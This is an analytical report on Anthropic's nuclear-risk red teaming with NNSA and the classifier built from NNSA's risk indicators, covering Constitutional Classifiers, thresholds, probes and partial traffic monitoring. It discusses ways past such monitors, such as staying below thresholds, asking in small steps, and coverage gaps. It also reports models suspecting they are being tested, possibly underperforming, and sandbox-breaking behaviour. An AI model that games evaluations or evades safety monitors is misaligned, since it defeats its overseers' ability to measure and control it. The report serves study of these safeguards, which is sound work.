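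The "top secret" label does not show whether the testers could work with Restricted Data. US law treats the two separately, and a computer system approved for one is not automatically approved for the other. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud, also built with Amazon Web Services, that it called the first to receive enterprise-wide authorization for Secret/Restricted Data. The agency intends to use it for design work, simulation and data analysis, and did not mention testing commercial models. NNSA may have had smaller approved systems in 2024, but Anthropic's public accounts do not specify what information the testers were allowed to type in.

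Those accounts give the dates, name the first two models and outline the method. They omit the number of testers, the questions, the standard for a dangerous answer and the results. They also leave out whether NNSA had access to a version of Claude without refusal training, as OpenAI's specialists did with o1. That would matter a great deal in interpreting a good result, because a refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that occasion but doesn't show what the model knows. Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests.

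### Nuclear risk in Anthropic's later reports

The fullest nuclear passage in these reports is a single paragraph in the Opus 4.5 card. In it, Anthropic says that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and does not publish NNSA's. It dates the formal partnership to February 2024, two months before the start date it gave elsewhere. The parties may have signed an agreement in February and begun testing in April, but Anthropic does not explain the difference.

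The same card describes the capabilities Anthropic was trying to rule out. Its third safety level covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The fourth covers models that could substantially help a state program with moderate resources. Anthropic devoted many pages to its own biology tests against these thresholds but relied on NNSA for nuclear weapons, so readers have to take the nuclear conclusion on trust.

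Nuclear risk then became less prominent. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued the same month under a new version of the company's safety policy, covers four categories of catastrophic risk that do not include nuclear weapons: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. The company wrote that it was concentrating on a few particularly salient risks and that other teams handled further concerns.

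Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, follows the new scheme. Its table of contents lists chemical and biological evaluations but no nuclear section. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable is the version open to the public. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described Fable's special safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology.

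This change in what Anthropic reports doesn't necessarily mean that NNSA stopped testing. The agency could have continued without a heading in the system card, particularly since the earlier cards never gave its results. The company's dispute with the government is an unlikely explanation for the change, because President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology came on February 27, and the company had probably settled its new risk categories before then. Anthropic may have judged biological weapons the more urgent danger, as it had when it chose which tests to run itself. The newest reports contain less information about NNSA's role than the one from November 2025.

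### Who asked for the testing

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their own safety tests to the government, but it did not require them to hand their models over to NNSA. It also directed the Department of Energy to develop tools for evaluating whether AI models could generate outputs that posed nuclear, biological or other threats. Anthropic and NNSA began their work a few months later.

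The national security memorandum of October 2024 called for fast, systematic testing and for facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests, including tests with Restricted Data. Evaluators were to examine models as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out more of their abilities. NNSA had already been red teaming one company's model, Claude, for six months, and the memorandum made such testing a standing task for the agency.

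Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, and had officials review Biden's national security memoranda. After the election, Axios had asked whether partnerships like Anthropic's would survive the change of government. Anthropic's lasted at least until the dispute of 2026, and the classifier appeared seven months after the revocation. Because the partnership had always been voluntary, it was less vulnerable to the loss of the order, but either side could end it.

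A second agency, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, deals with AI companies on a broader range of risks. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In July, the AI Action Plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies with relevant expertise. CAISI is thus the companies' general point of contact, while the nuclear expertise remains at NNSA and its laboratories.

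CAISI's testing was voluntary too. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, access to models at various stages of development. Both tested Claude Opus 4.5 before its release, and their tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Anthropic promised them a lightly redacted copy of its capabilities report, containing more than it showed the public.

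Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three outside testers of the model behind Fable 5.2: the UK institute, Frontier Design and METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own. None is a US agency. The article mentions them while discussing unsafe behavior by the model itself, so it is weak evidence about testing for nuclear risks, classified or otherwise.

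### What a clean result would prove

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist, doubts that Claude could reveal nuclear secrets. She argues that if NNSA's staff questioned it for a year and got nothing dangerous, that would be weak evidence of how good their questions were. If the model never had the information, even poor questions would fail to elicit it. A classifier built from that testing would then be based on inconclusive results.

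The logic is sound, although nobody outside the partnership knows whether the result was clean. How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the testers were to find dangerous knowledge if it was there. In a hypothetical case, experts put the chance that a model holds a particular piece of dangerous knowledge at 20 percent before the test. If the testers would find it nine times out of ten when it is there, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If they would find it only three times out of ten, the chance falls only to about 15 percent, and the year of work has changed very little. Nobody can tell from the clean result alone which of these two situations applies.

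Chemists routinely check a test for a contaminant by adding a known amount of the contaminant to some samples and seeing whether the test finds it. NNSA could check its own testing in a similar way, using models that are identical except that some have had extra training on information the testers are supposed to find. The testers would not know which models had the extra training. If they found 45 of 50 planted items, a clean result on an ordinary model would be much stronger evidence that it lacks such information than if they found 15.

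Planting real weapons secrets in a model would make the model dangerous. By Zhang and Henderson's reasoning, its parameters might be Restricted Data, and the model could never leave a classified computer. A safer test would plant obscure but harmless technical facts, connected to one another in the way that pieces of weapons knowledge are. This test would measure how well people find hidden knowledge in general, and someone would still have to argue that these facts were a realistic substitute for weapons secrets.

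Planted facts also test only how well a team searches, and a thorough search can still miss a whole subject that nobody thought to include. One remedy is to have some experts list the subjects and others, who have not seen the list, write the questions. Another is to have two teams work separately and compare what they find. If one team found 20 worrying answers, the other found 15, and 10 were the same, a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations would put the total at about 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10). Together the teams found 25 different answers, so about five would remain unfound. The estimate is too low if both teams have the same blind spots, which is likely when everyone trained at the same few laboratories. The method also gives no estimate when both teams find nothing, so planted facts are still needed.

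The choice of testers can matter as much as the questions. When Anthropic had chemistry experts try to misuse Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist. A third, using the same scale, gave it zero, the score for a model that offers nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. If Anthropic had hired only the third expert, the test would have raised no concern.

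Refusals can also distort the result, even when testers use a version without refusal training. Anthropic found that such a version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of dual-use and harmful biology tasks. A model might also answer differently if it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no case of it deliberately underperforming, but according to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Planted facts help here too, since a model that hid what it knew would presumably hide some of them.

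Evaluators also need to decide beforehand what result would count as dangerous. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi complained that Anthropic's biology scores keep rising without the company clearly stating which score would cross the next threshold. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Anthropic distinguishes tests that can rule out a danger from tests that can establish it. A model that fails an easy test of the first kind is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes needs a harder test. NNSA may well use such thresholds, but neither it nor Anthropic has published any.

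Finally, a clean test result goes out of date because it applies only to one model with one set of tools. A model that could not assemble an answer from memory in 2024 might assemble it today with web search and several hours to work. Zhang and Henderson want evaluations to cover systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through autonomous research, an ability that a question-and-answer session would not reveal.

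Khlaaf's objection is weaker against the classifier than against a claim that Claude is safe. NNSA's specialists know from studying weapons which subjects matter in a weapons program, so they could write a useful list of warning signs even if the tests of Claude were uninformative. The red teaming could add information about how people ask a chatbot about these subjects, but Anthropic has not disclosed how much of the list came from the tests and how much from the specialists' existing knowledge.

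NNSA could publish much of this without revealing secrets. For example, it could report how many planted items its testers found and whether the testers had access to a model without refusal training, while keeping every question and answer classified.

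## What counts as a warning sign

NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators for Anthropic, and Anthropic built the classifier from it. A risk indicator is a topic or technical detail that suggests a conversation may concern the development of a nuclear weapon. Neither has published any of the list's entries, so outsiders know it only from brief descriptions.

Axios reported that NNSA developed the list during its year of red teaming, when the testers may have learned what a request for help looks like in a chat. People usually paste in half a calculation and ask what went wrong, or ask for a summary of a paper, rather than naming topics as a textbook's index does.

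According to Anthropic, the list is meant to separate conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The company told the journalist Matthew Gault that the list consisted of specific topics and technical details and was "controlled but not classified".

People without security clearances had to read the list to turn it into a program for Claude's public traffic. If NNSA had classified the list, only cleared staff could have done that work, on computers approved for classified information. But without any conditions from NNSA, anyone who received a copy could have posted it online.

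### Sensitive but unclassified nuclear information

The US government's name for information between these extremes is controlled unclassified information, or CUI. It is not secret, but officials may share it only under set conditions. The National Archives keeps a registry of CUI categories, and according to the Federal Register (2021) agencies may not use any others. At least four of the categories deal with nuclear matters:

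- *General Nuclear* covers information about nuclear reactors, materials or security. Its legal basis includes the export rules for nuclear technology.
- *Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (UCNI) covers certain design and security information about the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities, materials and weapons.
- *Safeguards Information* covers the physical protection of nuclear material and the detailed security measures at facilities.
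- *Nuclear Security-Related Information* covers other information that could help a terrorist plan an attack, such as the exact location and quantity of radioactive material.

The choice of category affects which controls apply. According to the Department of Energy's *CUI Categories*, some categories share one standard set of controls, while others have their own.

Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) has its own criteria, set out in the regulation *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008), which was still in force in August 2026. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) requires that the information belong to the government and concern its nuclear defense programs. It must also cover the design of certain nuclear plants, cover the security of plants and material, or be weapons information that was once Restricted Data. Finally, officials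 must expect that its release would significantly increase the likelihood of someone illegally producing a nuclear weapon, or stealing or sabotaging nuclear material. Basic science is exempt.

Of the four categories, UCNI seems the best fit for the indicator list, because the list concerns weapons development and two of the other categories are mostly about guarding sites and materials. The access rules would suit the partnership too. Someone who needs UCNI for government-authorized work can receive it without a clearance if their organization has a formal agreement with the government. Recipients must keep documents in a locked drawer or a secure area and encrypt them before sending them electronically. In 2015, a violation could cost up to $160,000.

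This is only an inference, because the list might fall under General Nuclear, or its entries might fall under different categories. The department also restricts unclassified topics taken from its secrecy guides to people who need to know them. The public does not know which rule applies to the indicators, so it does not know what Anthropic may do with them or what penalty a leak would carry.

### Keywords, secrecy guides and export lists

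A keyword filter flags any text that contains a banned word, regardless of context. A filter that banned "Trinity", the name of the first atomic test, would flag questions about Christian theology and Trinity College Dublin. It would also miss a dangerous question that used different words. An indicator describes a subject instead, and because Anthropic's classifiers are language models, they can assess whether a passage as a whole is about that subject.

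The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) mentions "classifiers to flag keywords" as a possible safeguard, but also gives a good reason to want more than keyword flagging. In biology or chemistry, experts can often point to knowledge that is harmful by itself. The Forum found this difficult for nuclear security. It was discussing theft and sabotage, where the danger is that someone gets past a site's defenses. The difficulty is at least as great for weapons physics, because so much of it is also reactor physics.

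The Department of Energy has long had human classifiers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), trained employees called derivative classifiers mark documents by comparing them with classification guides, which are detailed written instructions on whether specific information is secret. The guides protect facts that the government already knows and wants to keep secret. The reader's intentions do not affect the marking.

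A secrecy guide and an indicator list would overlap only partly. The department presumes that information about US weapon deployments and the special features of naval reactors is secret, but that information would be of little use to someone making a first bomb. Someone planning a weapon would probably start with questions whose answers are in any good library, and a derivative classifier would not mark those answers as classified.

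Export controls govern transfers of goods and technology. Under Part 810, an export control program run by NNSA, Americans need authorization to help with nuclear activities abroad. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Conference* page explains that this help includes sharing knowledge and expertise as well as documents. The department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* lists the activities covered, including uranium enrichment, fuel fabrication and reactor development. The requirements depend largely on who receives the technology. An American company can give commercial reactor designs to a French company under a general authorization, but it needs specific permission for many other countries. Part 810 does not restrict two US citizens from exchanging the same designs inside the United States.

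If Anthropic had built its classifier from the export list, it would flag engineers preparing a lawful reactor sale but have no entry for weapon design. Part 810 also excludes publicly available information and the results of fundamental research, which a model mostly learns from. But the department warns that unpublished analysis of public information may still fall under the rule. It was answering a question about company seminars, though an answer that Claude assembles from several public papers is arguably the same sort of analysis.

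### The trouble with a precise list

An indicator that read only "uranium enrichment" would flag people reading about nuclear negotiations with Iran, along with many engineers. NNSA could avoid flagging most of them by narrowing the indicator to the specific problems that stall new weapons programs. But anyone who read the list would then learn what those problems were, which a new program would otherwise have to find out for itself. If NNSA keeps the list vague to avoid this, it has to choose between indicators so broad that they flag legitimate study and indicators so few that they miss weapons work.

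The Department of Energy already restricts much smaller disclosures. It forbids people with access to Restricted Data to comment on whether something in the open literature is accurate or secret, because confirming it can do greater damage. A list of indicators would confirm many such details at once, even if every entry came from a published paper, because people who know how weapons work would have chosen the entries.

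Under the department's rules, officials may classify a large collection of unclassified pieces because of which pieces it includes, how they are arranged or how complete it is. Before giving Anthropic a full list with the secret facts deleted, NNSA would therefore have had to check that the remaining entries did not together reveal a secret. A more complete list would be more useful to Anthropic's engineers but harder to release.

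Limiting who sees the list eases the problem, because NNSA can write more precise entries for a few engineers than for the public. Users never see the list, and if the classifier only flags conversations, they do not see its labels either. Blocking an answer, by contrast, would show them that a subject was sensitive. The arrangement depends on Anthropic's security, because a copy stolen from the company would be as informative as one stolen from NNSA. The classifier needs similar protection, because its instructions or training examples presumably contain much of the list.

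NNSA's list of warning signs omits classified details even though few people see it. Sometimes a classified fact is what makes a question alarming. NNSA can then list a broader, unclassified subject that includes the fact, which flags more innocent people, or leave the subject out, which lets the question pass. Anthropic's engineers cannot tell which it did. They also cannot tell which of two similar-looking conversations would worry a weapons designer.

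The Frontier Model Forum thinks nuclear security experts can tell AI developers about credible threats without revealing sensitive details. But it warns that developers who lack realistic information will struggle to design good tests and to decide how much risk is too much.

NNSA could measure how much the omissions weaken the unclassified list. Cleared specialists would label invented conversations using everything they know, and a second group would label the same conversations using only the list. If the two groups disagreed on 3 conversations out of 200, the list would have lost very little, but 40 disagreements would mean Anthropic was working with a poor substitute for the specialists' full knowledge. The agency could publish the number of disagreements and keep the conversations secret.

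### Five hard cases

A label can depend on the topic, the level of detail, the user's purpose or the sequence of questions. The following users are invented, and Anthropic has not said publicly how its classifier would treat them.

A question about chain reactions may come from a student of reactor physics, so its label should depend on the detail requested rather than the topic. The Department of Energy separates open from secret information in much the same way. It presumes that basic science and information about civilian power reactors are open, apart from enrichment technology, and that information about how materials behave in a nuclear explosion is secret if it is "principally useful only" for weapons work. Coursework should stay well on the open side. Only a weapons specialist can judge where further detail stops being useful for anything but weapons, so NNSA has to set the limit,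 which Anthropic can then apply.

A historian of the Manhattan Project asks about nuclear weapons from the first message, so a classifier that went by topic would flag the whole conversation. Here too, flagging should depend on the detail requested. Questions about people, budgets and decisions are harmless, and the department presumes that the dates, places and approximate yields of US nuclear tests are unclassified. However, it presumes that detailed weapon designs are classified, including those of weapons the United States retired long ago. A leak does not automatically declassify information, so a historian may own a book that contains classified information without knowing it, and Anthropic's reviewers would not know either. A close case would need a government classification official, who could not confirm to the historian that the book was right.

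A medical isotope researcher may ask technical questions about highly enriched uranium, so topic and detail can both mislead. The purpose of the questions matters most in this case. Anthropic cannot verify what a stranger says about their job, but someone who knows the field can judge whether the questions make sense for it. Part 810 deals with the same overlap between medical and weapons-related work. It does not cover isotope production that uses no plutonium or enriched uranium, and it gives a general authorization to certain ways of extracting molybdenum for medical use. Isotope production specialists and the NNSA staff who helped producers change their methods are the best judges of a doubtful conversation.

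An arms-control inspector might ask which signs distinguish a secret weapons program from a civilian one. A government trying to hide such a program could ask the identical question. The correct label depends entirely on the asker's purpose, which can't be proved from the text. Part 810 gives a general authorization for International Atomic Energy Agency inspections of US reactors and requires that they be reported, but there the plant operator and the government know who the inspectors are. An AI company could imitate this by verifying where certain customers work. Otherwise, the best outcome is probably that the classifier flags the conversation and a human reviewer clears it. Even with better indicators, someone would still need to check with the inspector's employer, which can settle the matter.

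The last user asks in small steps, and no single message looks alarming. Only the sequence can justify a label, so whoever assigns it has to consider the whole conversation. Under government secrecy rules, two or more unclassified facts can likewise form a classified statement when combined in a particular way. A derivative classifier may mark such a combination. For a large collection of facts that no guide covers, the director of the department's Office of Classification decides whether the collection as a whole is Restricted Data.

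An unclassified indicator list is weakest against this last user. If naming two facts together reveals classified information, an indicator that names both is also classified, and NNSA cannot put it on the list. NNSA could tell Anthropic to look more closely at conversations that combine several listed topics. That would help, but a student's homework over a semester might cover related topics in much the same way. NNSA's specialists might be able to tell the student from this user, but Anthropic holds the conversations they would need to review.

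### Trust in whoever chooses the indicators

A government official who decides whether a document contains the sensitive information known as UCNI must complete an approved course, pass a test, and retake the test at least every three years. At Anthropic, the policy and safeguards teams turned NNSA's indicators into a classifier, so how they interpreted each indicator also affects who gets flagged.

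Oliver Stephenson, of the Federation of American Scientists, raised the concern in Gault's article that outsiders have to trust whoever decides what goes into the classifier. A student whose conversation is flagged cannot look up the entry responsible and argue that it is too broad, and a nuclear engineer who could spot an obvious gap has no chance to point it out.

Government secrecy rules contain some protection against bad decisions. The department may not classify new nuclear information if there is significant doubt about the need, and people with access can challenge a classification they think is wrong. The Code of Federal Regulations also forbids officials to use the UCNI label to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, and requires a quarterly report justifying each new kind of information they apply it to. These provisions limit what the government may withhold, but they don't give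 anyone a way to object that an indicator is a poor sign of weapons work. NNSA has not said publicly whether it includes indicators it is unsure about.

NNSA could open some of this to criticism without publishing the list. The department's public secrecy regulation already lists, in broad terms, which subjects the department presumes secret and which it presumes open. NNSA and Anthropic could publish a similar list of subjects that the classifier should normally treat as benign, such as reactor coursework, isotope production and the history of the bomb. Teachers and researchers could then point out what was missing, and a would-be weapons builder would learn little beyond what the regulation already reveals.

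## How the classifier was built and put to use

Anthropic and NNSA developed the classifier iteratively. Anthropic wrote the program and generated test questions, and NNSA judged the results.

### The development cycle

Anthropic describes the work that followed the year of red teaming roughly like this:

1. NNSA gave the company its list of risk indicators and some example prompts.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier.
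3. Starting from NNSA's examples, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, which are invented test questions that no real user typed. It intended some to be concerning and the rest benign.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
5. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores agreed with the labels the prompts were supposed to have. Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and the cycle began again.

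There were more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

Anthropic could spot mismatches without NNSA's help, such as when it wrote a prompt to be concerning and the classifier labeled it benign. But it could not tell on its own whether the label it expected was right. For example, an employee might write a reactor physics question that sounds alarming to a layperson and mark it as concerning, when a weapons specialist would recognize an ordinary homework problem and correct the label. Without the specialist, Anthropic would have tried to fix a classifier that was already right.

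The company has not disclosed how many times the cycle ran, how many labels NNSA disputed, or whether each round used new prompts. New prompts matter because a classifier repeatedly revised on the same 300 prompts can fit those but perform poorly on others.

### Synthetic prompts as a bridge between secrecy and privacy

Anthropic says limits on sharing information, rather than technical problems, were the hardest part of the project. NNSA had to keep certain information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so neither could show the other its most realistic test material.

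A synthetic prompt avoids both problems. It belongs to no user, so NNSA staff can read it without intruding on anyone's privacy. NNSA can also label a prompt as concerning without explaining why, which keeps the secret reasoning inside the agency.

Even unexplained verdicts, though, can show Anthropic's engineers roughly where NNSA's specialists draw the line, as when NNSA marks one version of a question as benign and a slightly more detailed version as concerning. The classifier needs some of this information, but after several hundred verdicts the engineers would know a good deal. NNSA would therefore have to review its corrections as a set, much as it had to review the indicator list.

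Synthetic prompts also contain only what their writers think of. After the classifier ran on real conversations, Anthropic reported that actual traffic was "more complex and surprising" than the test set, and that many real conversations fall into gray areas that are hard to invent. In the published account, NNSA's role ends with the synthetic prompts. When the classifier flagged real users, Anthropic decided which flags were mistakes and mentions no help from weapons specialists in doing so.

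The company could involve the specialists again by rewriting a difficult real conversation to remove everything that could identify the person, keeping the technical content, and sending it to NNSA as a new synthetic case. It has not said whether it does this.

### What Anthropic has not disclosed about the program

Anthropic has not disclosed what kind of model the classifier uses, how large the model is, or how the classifier's parts fit together. It also has not said whether it trained the classifier or only prompted an existing model.

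Engineers make a prompted classifier by writing the indicators and some instructions into the prompt of a general-purpose model. They can change it in minutes by editing the text, which would suit a project in which NNSA kept sending corrections. They make a trained classifier by adjusting a model's parameters using many labeled examples. This takes longer, but a small specialized model can then do work that would otherwise need a large one, so it costs less to run on heavy traffic.

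Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to "train and test" the classifier, but the company mentioned only testing. Axios also conflated NNSA's list of indicators with the synthetic prompts, so its wording is weak evidence that any training took place. A few hundred examples would be a small training set compared with those for Anthropic's other classifiers.

The classifier's threshold is secret too. Anthropic refers to the classifier's "scores", which suggests that it gives each conversation a number and that the label depends on whether that number reaches a threshold. Suppose a homework question scores 0.2, a graduate student's unusually specific question 0.6 and a request for weapons help 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would flag both the student and the weapons request. A threshold of 0.7 would flag only the weapons request, but it would miss any weapons request that scored 0.65.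 Moving the threshold is the simplest way to trade missed cases against false alarms, and it doesn't require changing the model.

Publishing the threshold would help people who want to stay just below it, so Anthropic has a reason to keep it private. That reason is weaker for the type of model, which the company has disclosed for other classifiers.

### Constitutional Classifiers, a method Anthropic did publish

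In January 2025, seven months before the nuclear announcement, Anthropic researchers published *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a detailed account of how to build filters of this general kind. They wanted to stop jailbreaks that work on almost every dangerous question in a field, because those would let a person without expertise get through a long technical process. Their method has three stages.

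The researchers first write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that describes what the model may and may not help with. Their chemical weapons example permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and restricts help with acquiring or purifying certain chemicals. They found that including the permitted uses was essential for limiting wrongful refusals. The paper's appendix contains full constitutions, but NNSA's indicators remain private.

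Next, a language model turns the rules into examples. The researchers use a model trained to be helpful but never trained to refuse, since an ordinary assistant would decline to write the harmful examples. It writes questions across all the categories in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers multiply the examples by translating and rewording them, and they have a model invent more jailbreak attempts. They also add a large pool of ordinary requests, collected from contractors instead of users. The nuclear project likewise invented its prompts instead of using user data, partly because NNSA had secrets to protect.

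Finally, the researchers train two filters on the examples, an input filter for prompts and an output filter for answers. The output filter's task is harder because it must judge an answer before it is finished. It trains on complete, labeled answers and has to predict the label after every fragment of text. The training procedure adds up the errors at all those points, so a filter that recognizes a harmful answer only in its last sentence does badly. To help the filter keep its general command of language, the total also includes its errors in predicting the next fragment.

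During use, the software compares the output filter's score with a threshold at every fragment and stops the answer once the score is too high. With a threshold of 0.7 and successive scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, the answer would stop at the third fragment. The later drop to 0.4 makes no difference, because the user never receives that part. Sharma and colleagues found that the filter improved when they accounted for this in training by using the highest score so far as its prediction for the whole answer.

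They had started with prompted classifiers, which outside red teamers tested, and then moved to trained ones. Training let them fix weaknesses systematically and reduced the computing power the classifiers needed. An improved version still added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the model and raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 4 extra refusals in every 1,000 requests.

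Because of a software error in their trial, participants could receive up to 128 more fragments of an answer after the output filter had flagged it. Even when a filter flags an answer correctly, it may not protect anyone if the surrounding software responds too late.

### Later versions

In the original design, the input filter checks only the question and the output filter checks only the answer. This is a weakness because an answer may look harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both filters with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then evaluates the answer, as it is generated, in the context of the whole conversation. It was harder to bypass than the two filters but used about 50 percent more compute.

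To reduce the cost, the researchers put a small classifier in front of a large one. The small classifier checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious, about a tenth of the traffic. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because they lead to a closer look, not a refusal. The small classifier costs about a third as much per exchange as the large one. Checking 100 exchanges therefore costs as much as running the large classifier about 43 times (33 for the first stage and 10 for the second), and the small classifier accounts for roughly 77 percent of the total.

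The researchers then further reduced the computation needed for the first stage by using a linear probe. As a language model writes, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, for each fragment of text. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. To keep one odd word from causing an exchange to be flagged, the researchers average the probe's totals over several neighboring fragments during training. For example, totals of 0, 0, 8 and 0 average 2, while four consecutive totals of 8 average 8.

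The final system uses a probe for the first stage and combines a probe with a separate classifier for the second. Cunningham and colleagues tried it on real traffic in a shadow deployment, which records a filter's labels without letting them affect users. The system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges and used less than a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs. Anthropic has kept developing the filters in its products, and in 2026 it tested three generations of its filters for biological weapons.

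The constitutions in the 2026 experiments covered nuclear weapons along with chemical, biological and radiological ones, but no public source shows that Anthropic built the NNSA classifier by this method. Both projects began with written descriptions of what is dangerous and used synthetic examples, but a prompted classifier could do the same without sharing any other feature with the published system. Cunningham and colleagues show that monitoring every conversation can take little compute, so by 2026 limited compute was a weaker reason to cover only part of the traffic than it had been a year earlier.

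### An experimental monitor on part of the traffic

The NNSA classifier was already monitoring an undisclosed percentage of Claude traffic, as an experiment, when Anthropic announced it in August 2025. Partial coverage makes sense for an experiment because it limits the cost and the number of innocent people whose conversations are flagged while staff learn how the classifier behaves.

The protection the classifier gives depends on how Anthropic chooses which traffic to monitor. Suppose it monitors 10 percent of conversations, picked at random. If someone has 20 conversations about building a weapon, there is an 88 percent chance that the classifier examines at least one of them. If Anthropic picks accounts instead, the chance stays at 10 percent however many conversations the person has. Anthropic has not said which method it uses.

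A gap in coverage can also last for months. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### False flags from news about the Middle East

Anthropic reported two findings from the first weeks or months of real use. One was that the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, which had brought nuclear weapons into the news. The company didn't name the events, but Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, two months before the announcement.

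A second program corrected the mistake using what Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, or summarizing summaries, which it also uses to monitor Claude's operation of computers. The program reviewed multiple flagged conversations at once and identified them as harmless discussions of current events.

A single question about how close a country is to a bomb may touch on several indicators, but if dozens of such questions arrive in the same week and refer to the same air strikes, the news is the obvious explanation. Reading several conversations from one account could also help, by showing that the person asked about oil prices and the United Nations too. Anthropic has not said whether it groups conversations by account, by subject or in some other way.

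The finding shows that the classifier was still reacting partly to the topic. NNSA had written the indicators so that they wouldn't flag policy discussions, and questions about the news are similar to those. The synthetic prompts apparently included too few conversations like these, which is understandable if Anthropic generated the prompts before the events took place.

It also shows that the second step can correct a fairly easy kind of error, the false flags that arise when many people ask about the same well-known event. A lone isotope researcher with an unusual question would be a harder test, because there may be no similar conversations for comparison. Anthropic did not report how many false flags the summaries corrected, or whether they ever cleared a conversation that deserved attention. Wrongly clearing a conversation would be the more serious mistake, and it seems most likely during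 a wave of similar harmless questions.

This kind of correction works only if the company can wait before acting. If the classifier had been blocking answers on its own, people asking about the news would have been refused before a summary could show that their questions were harmless.

### Red teamers who did not know the classifier was running

The other finding came from Anthropic's own red teamers. They were doing routine tests of Claude with deliberately concerning prompts and didn't know the company had switched on the nuclear classifier. The classifier flagged their prompts as potentially harmful.

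Their ignorance makes this better evidence than another planned test would have been, because they could not have adjusted their prompts to suit the classifier, even unintentionally. The episode also tested the whole chain of software on live traffic, since the conversations reached the classifier and somebody noticed its flags. Only a test of the complete system can find faults like the 128-fragment error in the Constitutional Classifiers trial.

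Catching the red teamers' prompts is much weaker evidence about real threats. Red teamers are paid to write concerning prompts, and theirs may have been more obvious than the questions of someone trying to avoid attention. Anthropic also didn't report how many of their prompts the classifier missed. Its description would fit equally well if the classifier had flagged 38 out of 40 nuclear prompts or only 5.

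TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke* reported that, according to Anthropic, the classifier was already catching real-world misuse attempts. Anthropic had written that the classifier caught "concerning content", and its only example was of red teamers.

### Whether the classifier now blocks answers

Like Semafor, Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), from a nuclear industry trade publication, described Anthropic's approach as blocking, although the company had described flagging. Anthropic's comparison of the classifier to a spam filter may have added to the confusion, since a spam filter moves messages out of the inbox as well as labeling them.

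On a help page about its safety features, Anthropic lists detection models that flag harmful content and, separately, filters that may block a response when a detection model flags something. Anthropic could therefore turn a detection model into a blocking filter without rebuilding it, though it would probably want a higher threshold first.

Soon after the announcement, Anthropic had filters that blocked some nuclear requests. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for a model released in September 2025, tells users that a blocked message may have matched patterns associated with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The filters are meant to prevent long, end-to-end weapons projects without blocking general science and education. If they block a legitimate question, the user can rephrase it or continue with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's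 *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, written for software developers, calls the filters Constitutional Classifiers. Neither page mentions NNSA. A blocking filter could therefore have checked a nuclear question to Sonnet 4.5 while the NNSA classifier, a separate monitor, examined the same conversation.

In 2026 Anthropic described its blocking filters differently, and none of the three descriptions cited here lists a nuclear filter. The June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 refers to the standard blocking classifiers as covering chemical and biological use. It then adds new ones for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of frontier AI. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives users much the same list and explains that when a filter reacts, a less capable Claude model answers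 by default and a notice tells the user about the switch. Anthropic (2026), in its October summaries of newer models, again describes filters that detect and block help with chemical and biological weapons.

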